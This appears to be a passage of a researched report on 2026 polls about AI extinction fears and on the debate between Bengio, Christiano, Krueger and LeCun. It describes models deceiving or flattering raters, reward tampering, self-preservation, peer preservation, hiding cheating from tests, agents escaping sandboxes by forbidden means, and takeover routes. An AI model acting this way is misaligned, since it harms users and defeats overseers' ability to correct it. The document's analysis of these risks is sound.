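| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

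The poll questions differ too much to form a trend. The figure was 41% in March and 73% in late September, but the figures in between don't show a steady rise. Politico published its poll on 16 September, so some people may have answered before they had heard of Coxon.

Asking about concern is different from asking about likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can still be very concerned, as Bengio presumably would be, since he calls 1% unacceptable. It was also easy to say yes to Quinnipiac, which asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Politico did ask about the chance, but its 63% includes everyone who called the chance moderate, and "terrified", the word in Landymore's headline, describes those people poorly. Only 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity.

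How to interpret these polls also depends on the conditions in the question and on how people rate other risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk and, according to The Next Web, helped fund Bengio's LawZero, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to do significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Many people who expect those safeguards could still agree, and significant harm need not mean extinction. In an older YouGov poll, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but more said the same of nuclear weapons (70%) and an act of God (62%).

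Far fewer Americans consider extinction from AI likely when the question sets a shorter time limit. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023 and estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, against 22% within fifty. As reported, none of the questions in the table sets a ten-year limit, so the high percentages of 2025 and 2026 don't measure how many Americans believe what Fortune's headline suggested or what Hubinger said.

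Repeated questions are a better test of whether opinion moved. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In late September, after both warnings, the figure was 53%. The question isn't about extinction, but the results suggest that opinion had become more negative before the May story and that Coxon's resignation did little to worsen it. On extinction itself, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 and barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

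CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development rather than end it, despite worry about extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), the danger Bengio stresses. Bengio's less famous request, from the October interview, was that independent outsiders check the companies' safety methods. Most Americans (86%) supported a similar measure, making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development.

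## Bengio's argument and the researchers who share it

Fortune's May article gave Bengio's conclusion but little of his reasoning. He set that out first in his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* and again in a blog post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* The argument is much the same in both, but by 2026 he had real incidents to explain.

### How training could produce unwanted goals

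Bengio starts with how companies train their models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate human writing, including a large fraction of everything people have digitized. The people who wrote that text had goals, and Bengio thinks the patterns a model learns from it include those goals. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error as engineers adjust the network to make behaviour they judge good more likely. Companies use it to make models reason before answering, complete tasks with software tools, and behave in ways that human raters like.

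Bengio writes that raters can be "deceived, flattered, or left in the dark", so a model rewarded for their approval can learn to win it without doing what they wanted. Flattery is the everyday case, because raters often score an answer that tells them what they want to hear above a true one. Sinead Bovell, who interviewed Bengio for her newsletter in 2026, gives an example of the wider problem, in which an AI achieves a goal in a way the user would not have accepted. Someone asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant, and it hacks the restaurant to get one.

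Bengio says that "seek" and "try" are shorthand here, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight. He claims that a system trained this way behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, and continues to do so after the rewards stop.

The next step in Bengio's argument is that AI systems can develop a goal of preserving themselves. He had already argued that this could happen because a system can't complete its mission once switched off, and because it imitates people. In the September post he combines these explanations and extends the first, arguing that learning about the world and gaining control over it also help with almost any goal. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals.

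"Peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AIs, might help to separate the two causes. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that treats Bengio's proposed remedy as one layer of a larger safety system, attributes this behaviour to imitation of human drives, because breaking the rules is risky for the model and doesn't seem to help with the user's task. But Bengio also argues in his post that AIs have a rational reason to cooperate, because agents with overlapping goals do better when they coordinate. Some cases of peer preservation could come from that instead.

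Bengio describes AI systems as searching, approximately, for the actions most likely to achieve their goals, and says that larger models trained for longer are better at this search. He suggests predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. His argument depends heavily on this suggestion, because if training leaves a model with a mix of good and bad habits, extra capability needn't turn them into a plan. Bengio presents his explanations as hypotheses.

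How far ahead a system plans also matters. An AI that plans only a few minutes ahead has little reason to preserve itself, whereas one working on a task for weeks may well have to plan for the possibility that someone will switch it off. 董 reports that Bengio believes recent incidents showed AI planning over days or weeks, and that the danger will become much worse if this ability keeps improving.

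Companies try to train bad behaviour out of their models, but Bengio worries, as 董 reports, that they may be covering the problem up by rewarding and selecting the AIs that cheat without getting caught. When engineers penalize a deception they have noticed, the model may learn not to deceive, or it may learn only to avoid deceiving in ways they can notice. They can't easily tell which from the outside. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the models probably know when someone is testing them, so tests may not settle it either.

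### Influence over people, and the shortage of time

In the FAQ, Bengio explains further how an AI without a body could act through people. It could form an emotional bond with someone or pay them. Organized criminals, he says, would probably do well-paid work without knowing that their client was a machine. CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI persuasion* quotes him telling Bloomberg in June 2026 that studies show AI becoming better than people at changing minds. He was thinking mainly of political opinion and the threat to democracy.

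In the FAQ, Bengio also responds to the hope that a very intelligent machine would respect human values because it understood them. He argues that an AI can understand what people want without doing it. He adds that even humans find it hard to convey their intentions precisely to each other. Societies try to do so through laws, but corporations find loopholes all the time.

Bengio also argues that companies and countries can each have good reasons to cut corners on safety to stay in the race, even if all of them would be better off going slower. He told Goldman in January that leaders across the major laboratories share many of his concerns, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good. He called this motivated cognition, meaning that people don't allow themselves thoughts that threaten their self-image.

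Bengio says motivated cognition affected him too. He told 80,000 Hours that he had known about the risk of losing control for more than a decade but had paid it little attention, because he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about that work. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, pointed out that sceptics likewise explain away the people who worry, saying they have read too much science fiction. Such explanations are not evidence that a view is wrong, and Bengio agreed that one has to answer the other side's arguments one by one.

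Bengio also thinks progress could come in a sudden jump. The FAQ describes someone finding a better algorithm and running it with the computers and data companies already have, which might leave everyone else far behind overnight. AI that does AI research would make this more likely. In CEOInterviews' *AI Scientist Bengio* (2026), a transcript of the Bloomberg interview, he warns that a system nobody controls could put back doors into its successors. In the 80,000 Hours interview, his most urgent request to companies was not to use an untrusted AI to design the next one.

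In the FAQ he broke the overall risk into four statements and asked readers to put their own probability on each. All four assume that governments bring in no relevant new regulation:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
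- **D:** even if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

$$P_A \times \bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr) \times (1-P_D)$$

Someone who gives every statement a 50% chance gets about a 19% chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks dangerous misalignment is impossible, and so sets C to zero, still gets 12.5%, because people can misuse an obedient machine. The formula covers catastrophes in general, so it doesn't give the chance of extinction.

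### Scientist AI

Bengio proposes training the core of an AI system without having it imitate people or seek rewards, since both may give it unwanted goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), dated 14 July, describes this core, called the Predictor, and gives the mathematics Bengio had promised.

The Predictor differs from an ordinary language model mostly in how it learns from text. An ordinary model that reads "the Earth is flat" learns to produce similar sentences. The Predictor's training data would instead record that a certain person wrote, on a certain date, that the Earth is flat. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and program outputs would count as facts. The Predictor would then have to explain why people wrote what they did, and it would always consider "the claim is true" as one explanation. That is often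 the best explanation, because a single fact can account for many separate reports. For the flat Earth, a better explanation is that some people hold a false belief.

Users could then ask the Predictor what is probably true, whereas a language model tends to output what some person would say. Its answers would approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to a statement given all the data. Engineers would never reward it for the real-world effects of its answers. 80,000 Hours compares it to a weather model, which forecasts the weather without preferring any outcome.

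Ordinary computer code around the Predictor would control which of its answers are released. Before releasing one, the code would query the Predictor for the probability that the release would cause a specified harm, and it would withhold the answer if that probability was too high.

The central result of the paper concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Some share of the Predictors in each band would be dangerous even with the safety check in place. They call the largest such share $R_{\text{shell}}$, and write $C_{\text{bad}}$ for the most that training could multiply it. Then

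$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor} \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, one Predictor in a million is dangerous and training can raise that share at most tenfold, so the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in 100,000.

The inequality is reassuring only if both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because a Predictor would have to give many false reassurances, all consistent with one another, to help bring about a complicated disaster, and random errors would almost never be consistent in that way. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never takes the consequences of an answer into account, so it does not directly favour harmful patterns. Both arguments are plausible, but they do not measure either number in a working system. They also describe what the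 labelling of the training data must achieve, but do not supply a finished method.

Even so, this mathematics is the main reason for Bengio's optimism, which he told Goldman in January had risen "by a big margin". He said it came from a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough. In April he told 80,000 Hours that he had spent about eight months turning intuitions he had held for almost two years into precise conditions for safety. He must therefore have started around August 2025, before he gave the October interview.

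### What he was saying in May

By the time 80,000 Hours recorded its May interview on 16 April, Bengio no longer thought that humanity losing control of AI, the danger in Fortune's headline, was the most likely catastrophe. He thought it was "probably even more likely" that a small group of people would use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship. He said such a regime would be harder to overthrow than the fascist and Soviet ones because it would have far better tools for surveillance and for shaping opinion.

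Bengio said he changed the order because he could now see a way to avoid losing control by accident, whereas Scientist AI would do nothing to stop people from misusing an honest machine. This reasoning is weaker than it sounds, because a safe method lowers the risk only if companies adopt it, and in the same interview he complained that companies were focusing only on small changes to their current methods.

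His political proposal was a treaty in which a group of countries, probably democracies at first, would agree to develop advanced AI safely, never use it to dominate others, and share the benefits. He argued that no single company or government should hold that much power. He also wanted governments to fund research on how rivals such as the United States and China could check that each was keeping to an agreement.

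### Objections to Scientist AI

The most practical objection is that companies want agents, and a machine that only predicts isn't one. Bengio conceded to Wiblin that he could have explained this better. He said that once an honest Predictor exists, a user can ask it how likely an action is to achieve a goal safely, and using the answers to choose actions produces an agent. He believed the same kind of mathematics would guarantee the agent's safety, but the July paper doesn't cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

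Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such an agent could compete. One of them, Linch, imagined two armies, one with an AI that advises on where to aim and the other with an AI that holds the gun and shoots. Linch thought the second army would have the advantage and expected something similar in business. Wiblin raised a related doubt, asking why companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if, as Bengio claims, it might even be more capable than current systems. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too busy surviving the competition to try a different approach. Both reasons were plausible in April, but the first no longer applies because the mathematics is in the July paper.

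One technical objection is that a network may contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its output. Researchers call extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI deals with part of the problem by making the system express its reasoning in statements that people can read and the Predictor can check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a full solution, because the network might contain beliefs that it can't express in words. For those, they rely on their earlier argument that steering events through hidden beliefs would take a coordinated pattern of errors, which should be rare. Their guarantee also doesn't cover unintentional mistakes, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several Predictors.

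In *AI Safety*, the Predictor forecasts risks, such as those of a software patch that an agent proposes to install. The paper recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

80,000 Hours reports that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match. At the time, LawZero had raised about $35 million, and a frontier model would cost billions. LawZero's researchers planned to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. They also planned to adapt existing models, which is faster but loses the mathematical guarantees.

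When Wiblin asked about this race against time, Bengio said that he saw no better path and that, with so much at stake, it would be irrational not to try, even without a guarantee of success. This is a good argument for funding the research, but it gives no reason to expect results in time. Canadian and German funding, worth about 216 million US dollars, has since reduced the money problem but not solved it.

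Michael Dickens, another commenter on the forum, thought Scientist AI would still end with everyone dead. Even if the system gave honest warnings, he argued, many people wouldn't ask for them and would have it explain how to build superintelligence. Others would then rush to build it first. He considered the approach more promising in a world that had already banned superintelligence. Bengio's own view is fairly close to this, since he says technical safety isn't enough without international agreements.

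### Bengio after May

At the start of 2026, Bengio told Transformer that some of his concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In the Bloomberg interview of 4 June, he said that AI was not safe because companies were building systems "that we don't know how to control". When the interviewer said it felt too late, he answered that it wasn't.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Bengio began to describe loss of control as something people could already observe. In his TIME essay *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the summer's cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of loss of control. The essay appeared on 9 September, within a day of Jacob Coxon's resignation post, so he probably wrote it before he knew of the post.

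A week later, AFP published an interview with "We're losing control" in the headline. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) carries the full text, in which the phrase appears in only one quotation from him. There he is describing what the companies think: "there's a reason that companies are saying this is going too fast". He plainly agrees with them, but the headline presents his comment on their alarm as his own declaration. AFP also reports that he considers autonomous action by AI the central threat, although in April he had ranked human misuse higher. The July incident may have changed his mind, or AFP may simply have asked him about it.

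Bengio was more careful about extinction than the headlines about him suggested. He told AFP that AI might one day not need people to do things in the physical world, and that "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". He repeated that this was an extreme and said an AI shutting down a banking system would also be very serious. On 24 November, CBS News ran *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

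He has given several time frames over the years, for different things:

| Occasion | What he was talking about | Time frame |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio's FAQ, 2023 | Superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence; he had earlier expected 20 to 100 |
| October 2025 interview, as reported by Fortune | Major risks from AI | 5 to 10 years |
| Goldman, January 2026 | A technical solution | "a reasonable number of years" |
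| 80,000 Hours, April 2026 | Faster engineering work on Scientist AI | "the coming year or two" |
| RTL Today, September 2026 | AI that can act in the physical world without people | "Longer-term", in AFP's words |

None of these is a date for extinction, and he gives no such date in his quoted remarks up to November 2026. He also kept saying that the outcome depends on what people do. The September blog post calls the current path "not inevitable" and says governance and a different way of training can correct it. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said he was "totally at ease" with the possibility that he was wrong, and hoped he was.

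### Hinton, Christiano and Krueger

Several prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Christiano and David Krueger, agree with Bengio that AI could kill everyone. These three have explained why, but they were discussing the risk in general, not responding to his October interview with the Journal or the May story.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presents Hinton's and Christiano's statements as backing for the September warning from Anthropic.

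Hinton worries mainly because people have never made anything that might be smarter than themselves. According to 董, he told the BBC that such an AI could launch devastating cyberattacks or design very nasty viruses, and that it would have countless ways to wipe out humanity if it wanted to. Blocking each of them would be hopeless, so developers have to work out how to make an AI that doesn't want to wipe out humanity. In his FAQ, Bengio credits Hinton with another argument, that digital minds can pool what they learn. Many copies of a network can exchange trillions of numbers, while people pass on a few bits a second by talking.

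Hinton and Bengio differ over the remedy. Hinton, according to 董, wants to give an AI the right wishes, whereas Bengio wants the core of the system to have none. Hinton's approach would be easier to combine with the agents that companies are already building. But if Bengio is right about training, nobody yet knows how to choose what an AI wants or how to check the result.

Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards models for answers that people like. Bengio now considers that technique one source of the danger. Christiano also led the 2021 work on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Scientist AI only partly solves. For years he expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to turn out safe, so his change of mind is more informative than another warning from someone who was always pessimistic.

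In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His first reason is that AI may soon do AI research without human help. Each improvement would then provide more and better AI researchers, speeding up the next. He thinks full automation could take from several months to several years.

His second reason is close to Bengio's. Drawing on Business Insider, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告：AI失控将是灾难性的，大多数人可能丧命* (2026) ("OpenAI's new director gives a stern warning: losing control of AI would be catastrophic, and most people could die") reports that he has long thought reinforcement learning could in theory lead agents to undermine human control, gather resources and cover their tracks. He now regards recent incidents as evidence that this is more than a theoretical possibility.

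He considers the problem more urgent than Bengio does. In his Hinton Lecture in Toronto in November, he suggested that AI may try to take over within three years (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Of the laboratories' work on algorithms, he said, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If he is right about the timing, a remedy that needs "a reasonable number of years" may well come too late unless someone slows the race first.

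Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, finds Christiano's position absurd and asks why someone with such beliefs would sit on the board of a leading AI company. Christiano had already answered in September. He doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable, and he joined because he believed the company could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. Joining for that reason is consistent with being afraid, though Wilkins may think it naive.

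Krueger, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a former student of Bengio's, runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. Bengio credits Krueger with introducing him to these ideas. In a January 2026 essay, Krueger (2026) wrote that AI will surpass people across the board in roughly five years unless the world changes course. He thought extinction "could be more likely than not", a much stronger claim than Bengio's view that even a small chance of it is unacceptable.

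Krueger also describes a route to extinction he calls gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over society little by little. It doesn't require a machine to deceive or attack anyone, or any one system to have hidden goals, so an honest Predictor would not obviously prevent it. Krueger wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and says other measures may reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level.

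## Researchers who think AI will not become such a threat, or not soon

Searches found no named researcher who replied directly to the May story. A reply from Yann LeCun would probably have surfaced, because he gave so many interviews in 2026, but the searches could have missed a post or talk by a less quoted sceptic. The researchers below were responding to the general idea that AI could wipe out humanity, or to the events of summer and September 2026.

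Two of LeCun's remarks from spring 2026 were not replies to Bengio's warning, though they are easy to mistake for replies. In April he wrote on social media, about Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic". Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) shows that the topic was jobs, and that LeCun wanted people to ask economists instead. On 4 May, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", but this was eight days before Fortune republished Bengio's warning. Fortune covered the Axios interview in Angelo's *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (2026), but did not quote LeCun when it ran Bengio's warning a week later.

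### LeCun's long argument with Bengio

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start the Paris-based company AMI Labs. He and Bengio are friends who have disagreed in public since 2023. In June 2023, LeCun called the threat "preposterously ridiculous", Fortune reported. That October, he urged a "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers, who he believed trusted the technology, to speak up, in a post on his Facebook page.

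Bengio answered him there, and the argument drew more than 150 comments over a weekend. According to VentureBeat, Bengio said nobody yet understood how to design AI that was both powerful and safe. He compared releasing the code of powerful systems to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun replied that researchers should design systems to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes, and that plenty of money was already going into that work. He rejected the comparison with weapons, arguing that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, took Bengio's side on that point.

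VentureBeat's account of the exchange is mostly about policy, with very little on why an AI would or would not turn against people. Bengio took up that question in mid-2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he mentions his many debates with LeCun and goes through the objections he had heard. He doesn't say which objections came from LeCun, but several match LeCun's views closely.

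### The will to survive

LeCun thinks people who fear AI are projecting their own nature onto machines. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals try to survive, and some try to dominate others, because evolution favoured the ones that did. They argued that AI has no such history, so making it more intelligent won't give it a drive to survive or dominate.

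Bengio agrees that it would be a mistake to expect AI to have human instincts, and in his 2024 essay he uses the point against people who think a superintelligence would be kind. He gives other reasons an AI might try to preserve itself. The simplest is that someone could give it that goal on purpose, and he thinks a small minority of people would welcome machine overlords. He also argues that an AI has to keep running to finish almost any task.

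He also describes a route that researchers call reward tampering. A capable system trained to collect as much reward as possible might find that it gets the most by taking over whatever hands out the reward. To keep the reward coming, it would then have to stop people from taking back control, which in practice means protecting itself.

LeCun's evolutionary argument doesn't answer any of these, because none of them depends on an instinct. The argument is also weaker now than it was in 2019, because today's models learn by imitating people, who do want to survive. LeCun is right, though, that intelligence alone doesn't give a system a motive.

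The two men also disagree about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and that such incidents were "totally preventable". He called the sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained the agents, "leaky and horribly designed", and said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". The interview appeared on 1 October, after the September warnings, and doesn't mention Bengio's interview with the Journal.

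Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, had given much the same diagnosis on 1 September. 董 reports that he blamed weak containers rather than any inner tendency towards autonomy, but also called these models the most powerful cyberweapons ever created.

"Exactly" is too strong, because the agents did pursue their task but used means their supervisors had forbidden, and Bengio wrote in September that agents in the summer's incidents had coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified". Bengio's and LeCun's accounts differ less than they seem to. Bengio calls such behaviour misalignment, while LeCun calls it bad containment because he thinks a better sandbox would have stopped it. The break-in can be explained without a survival instinct, which is a point in LeCun's favour, but Bengio's argument doesn't depend on one either.

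### Language models and human-level AI

LeCun most often argues that the industry is building the wrong kind of machine. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text. He thinks human-level AI will need a world model, which is a learned ability to predict events in its surroundings and the effects of its own actions. People and animals use such predictions when they catch a ball or step around a puddle.

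Yann LeCun expressed doubts about current AI all year. Asked at a summit in India in February whether superintelligence was close, he replied "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). In April he told an audience that "AI sucks" because systems that handle language well fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he called people who expect language models to lead to superintelligence "LLM pilled". French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* also reports that he conceded the models are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding.

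LeCun does not claim that human-level AI is impossible, and his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round to pursue it by a method other than language models. He and Bengio disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. If AMI Labs succeeded, LeCun's scepticism about language models would offer no reassurance.

Some of his claims about the limits of language models did not survive 2026:

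| Claim | Where LeCun made it | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning" | Axios, May | Overtaken in mathematics in September, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
| Language models spread knowledge and do not generate it | French Tech Journal, VivaTech | Overtaken by the same result |
| They only predict one word after another and "cannot develop" real human intelligence skills | ThePrint, 2026 | A fair description of how they produce text, but a poor guide to what they can achieve |
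| There will be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year" | French Tech Journal, VivaTech | Open until the end of 2027 |

LeCun could answer that an agent which solves a famous problem is more than a language model, because it also uses software tools and can check its work. If so, the limits of a language model on its own matter less than he suggests.

By October LeCun had accepted some of this. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* ("Yann LeCun: 'AI ruling humanity is science fiction'") (박지은, 2026) reports that he told journalists in Seoul that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. This exception is large because much of AI research consists of mathematics and software, and the shortest route to superintelligence that Bengio describes is an AI that does AI research.

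In the 2024 essay, Bengio argues that such an AI would only have to match the best human researchers at AI research, not match people at everything. A company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it without a break. He thinks they could also speed up robotics, which LeCun considers the field furthest behind, so it might catch up before long.

He gave a broader version of this answer in February 2026. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that he called AI's intelligence "jagged", meaning very strong at some tasks and weak at others. AI may therefore never match people at every task, or the moment when it does may not matter. "We could well be in a world where AI already has these dangerous capabilities," he said. He wanted scientists to test for particular abilities instead.

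Bengio bases his argument about timing on uncertainty. He and most other researchers had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to take decades. Since laws and treaties take years to put in place, he thinks governments can't wait until everyone agrees that human-level AI is near. He conceded in 2024 that the chatbots of the time did not reason or plan as well as people, and that closing the gap might need new breakthroughs, so his case never depended on LeCun being wrong about those models.

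LeCun's argument is strongest on the physical world. At the RAISE Summit in Paris, he said that language models were "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video from industrial sensors. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) lists household robots and cars that can drive themselves anywhere as his examples of what is missing. The lack of capable robots matters more for extinction than for other disasters, because an AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to run power stations and repair computers would soon stop working. Bengio himself writes that a self-preserving AI would have a clear incentive to get rid of humanity once robots could do the physical work for it. If LeCun is right that capable robots are a long way off, so is that incentive, though an AI could still do enormous damage in the meantime.

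### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun bases his confidence that even very advanced AI can be safe on a design he calls objective-driven AI. In *Safety vs Innovation?*, Daou (2026) describes it as an attempt to build safety into the architecture. LeCun set out the basic mechanism in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

The machine would plan before acting. It would consider a possible series of actions, use its world model to predict the outcome, and score that outcome. One part of the score measures how far the outcome is from the goal. Other parts are guardrails, which add a penalty if the outcome breaks a safety rule. The machine then picks the actions with the lowest total. In simplified form,

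$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\Bigl[C\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)+\sum_i G_i\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $s$ is the present situation, $a$ a series of actions, $f$ the world model's prediction, $C$ the distance from the goal and each $G_i$ a guardrail penalty. A household robot might get a huge penalty for any plan in which it swings a knife near a person. Companies train today's language models to refuse dangerous requests, and users sometimes talk them out of it. LeCun's machine would calculate the penalties every time it made a plan, whatever the user had said.

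In his 2024 essay, Bengio raised a problem with safety instructions in general that applies directly to this design. He imagines an AI with a goal and a safety specification. If the AI can easily achieve the goal while respecting every reasonable reading of the specification, there is no problem. If the two are hard to combine, the AI has to search for a solution, and it is likely to find one that satisfies the specification's wording but not its purpose. A superintelligence would be better at finding such loopholes than any team of corporate lawyers.

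This is a serious problem for LeCun, because his machine is designed to search for the lowest score. If a guardrail mistakenly gives a harmful plan a low penalty, or the world model fails to predict the harm, the search may well settle on that plan. The knife rule is fairly easy to define, but a rule against manipulating people is much harder, because someone would have to express the difference between persuasion and manipulation as a number.

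LeCun answers that engineers solve problems like this all the time. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. He also said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear and take over. At VivaTech he said that email had brought spam and scams, and people had fixed those too.

The comparison with jets depends on gradual progress. Engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes and correcting the causes. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do this with a superintelligence. But if dangerous abilities arrive slowly, the early failures will be small enough to learn from. The break-in at Hugging Face could be one of those failures, and it will support LeCun's view if laboratories repair their sandboxes and the next generation of agents stays inside them.

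LeCun also doubts that only a few companies can be trusted with AI, and he wants many organisations to build on open models. Bengio disputes a common argument for openness, that good AIs would outnumber and defeat bad ones. He says greater numbers don't help if the attacker has the advantage. His example is a biological weapon, which someone can develop in secret and release all at once while the defenders still have to find a cure. Human armies rarely use such weapons because the disease might spread to their own side, but an AI intent on killing everyone would not have that reason to avoid them.

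Bengio and LeCun have had more in common since Bengio became more optimistic. Both think it is possible to build safe and very capable AI, and both want to replace companies' current training methods. Bengio would take the goals out of the system's core, whereas LeCun would keep goals and add constraints. They disagree most about what will happen before either design is ready. LeCun expects language models to stall well short of anything that could take over, while Bengio fears that companies will build such a system with current methods.

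### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more interested in what happens when AI is used in the world than in what it can do in a laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025, sets out their view that AI is a tool people can remain in charge of. They call it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which leaves room for it to be important. They reject the tendency, common among both optimists and pessimists, to treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

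They argue that a new technology changes society in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations slowly learn to use them. Factory owners, for instance, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to reorganise their buildings and their employees' work. AI may move quickly through the early stages and still take a long time to change hospitals, courts or schools.

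In November 2026 they restated this view with Rishi Bommasani while announcing a new research organisation, STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new ability and its effects on society. In their view, many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down because they too assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Others see only the obstacles and want to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and his co-authors think people should take both seriously.

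They give the example of medicine, where an enthusiast may predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years no matter who discovers the drug. The three agree with the sceptic about the trials, but think the useful work starts with finding ways to make testing faster without making it less safe.

They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which LeCun tends to dismiss. They therefore disagree with Bengio mostly about how soon and how severely such progress would affect the world. They don't name Bengio or claim that a catastrophe is impossible.

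Because they expect powerful models to spread, they doubt that anyone can rely on making every model safe or restricting access to the dangerous ones. They call for a range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider resilience the most neglected. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident. One example is fixing software flaws faster, which would help against both a criminal with a downloaded model and an agent that had escaped from its developer.

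Their argument about slow institutions is convincing for jobs, medicine and economic growth, where little changes until people adopt the technology. It is weaker for loss of control, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any institution having to adopt them first. To threaten all of humanity, however, an escaped AI would still need laboratories, materials, money and people's cooperation, and it would have to get them without anyone stopping it. Bengio answers that it could pay or persuade people to help. It is hard to say how much these obstacles would slow it down, because nobody has seen such an attempt.

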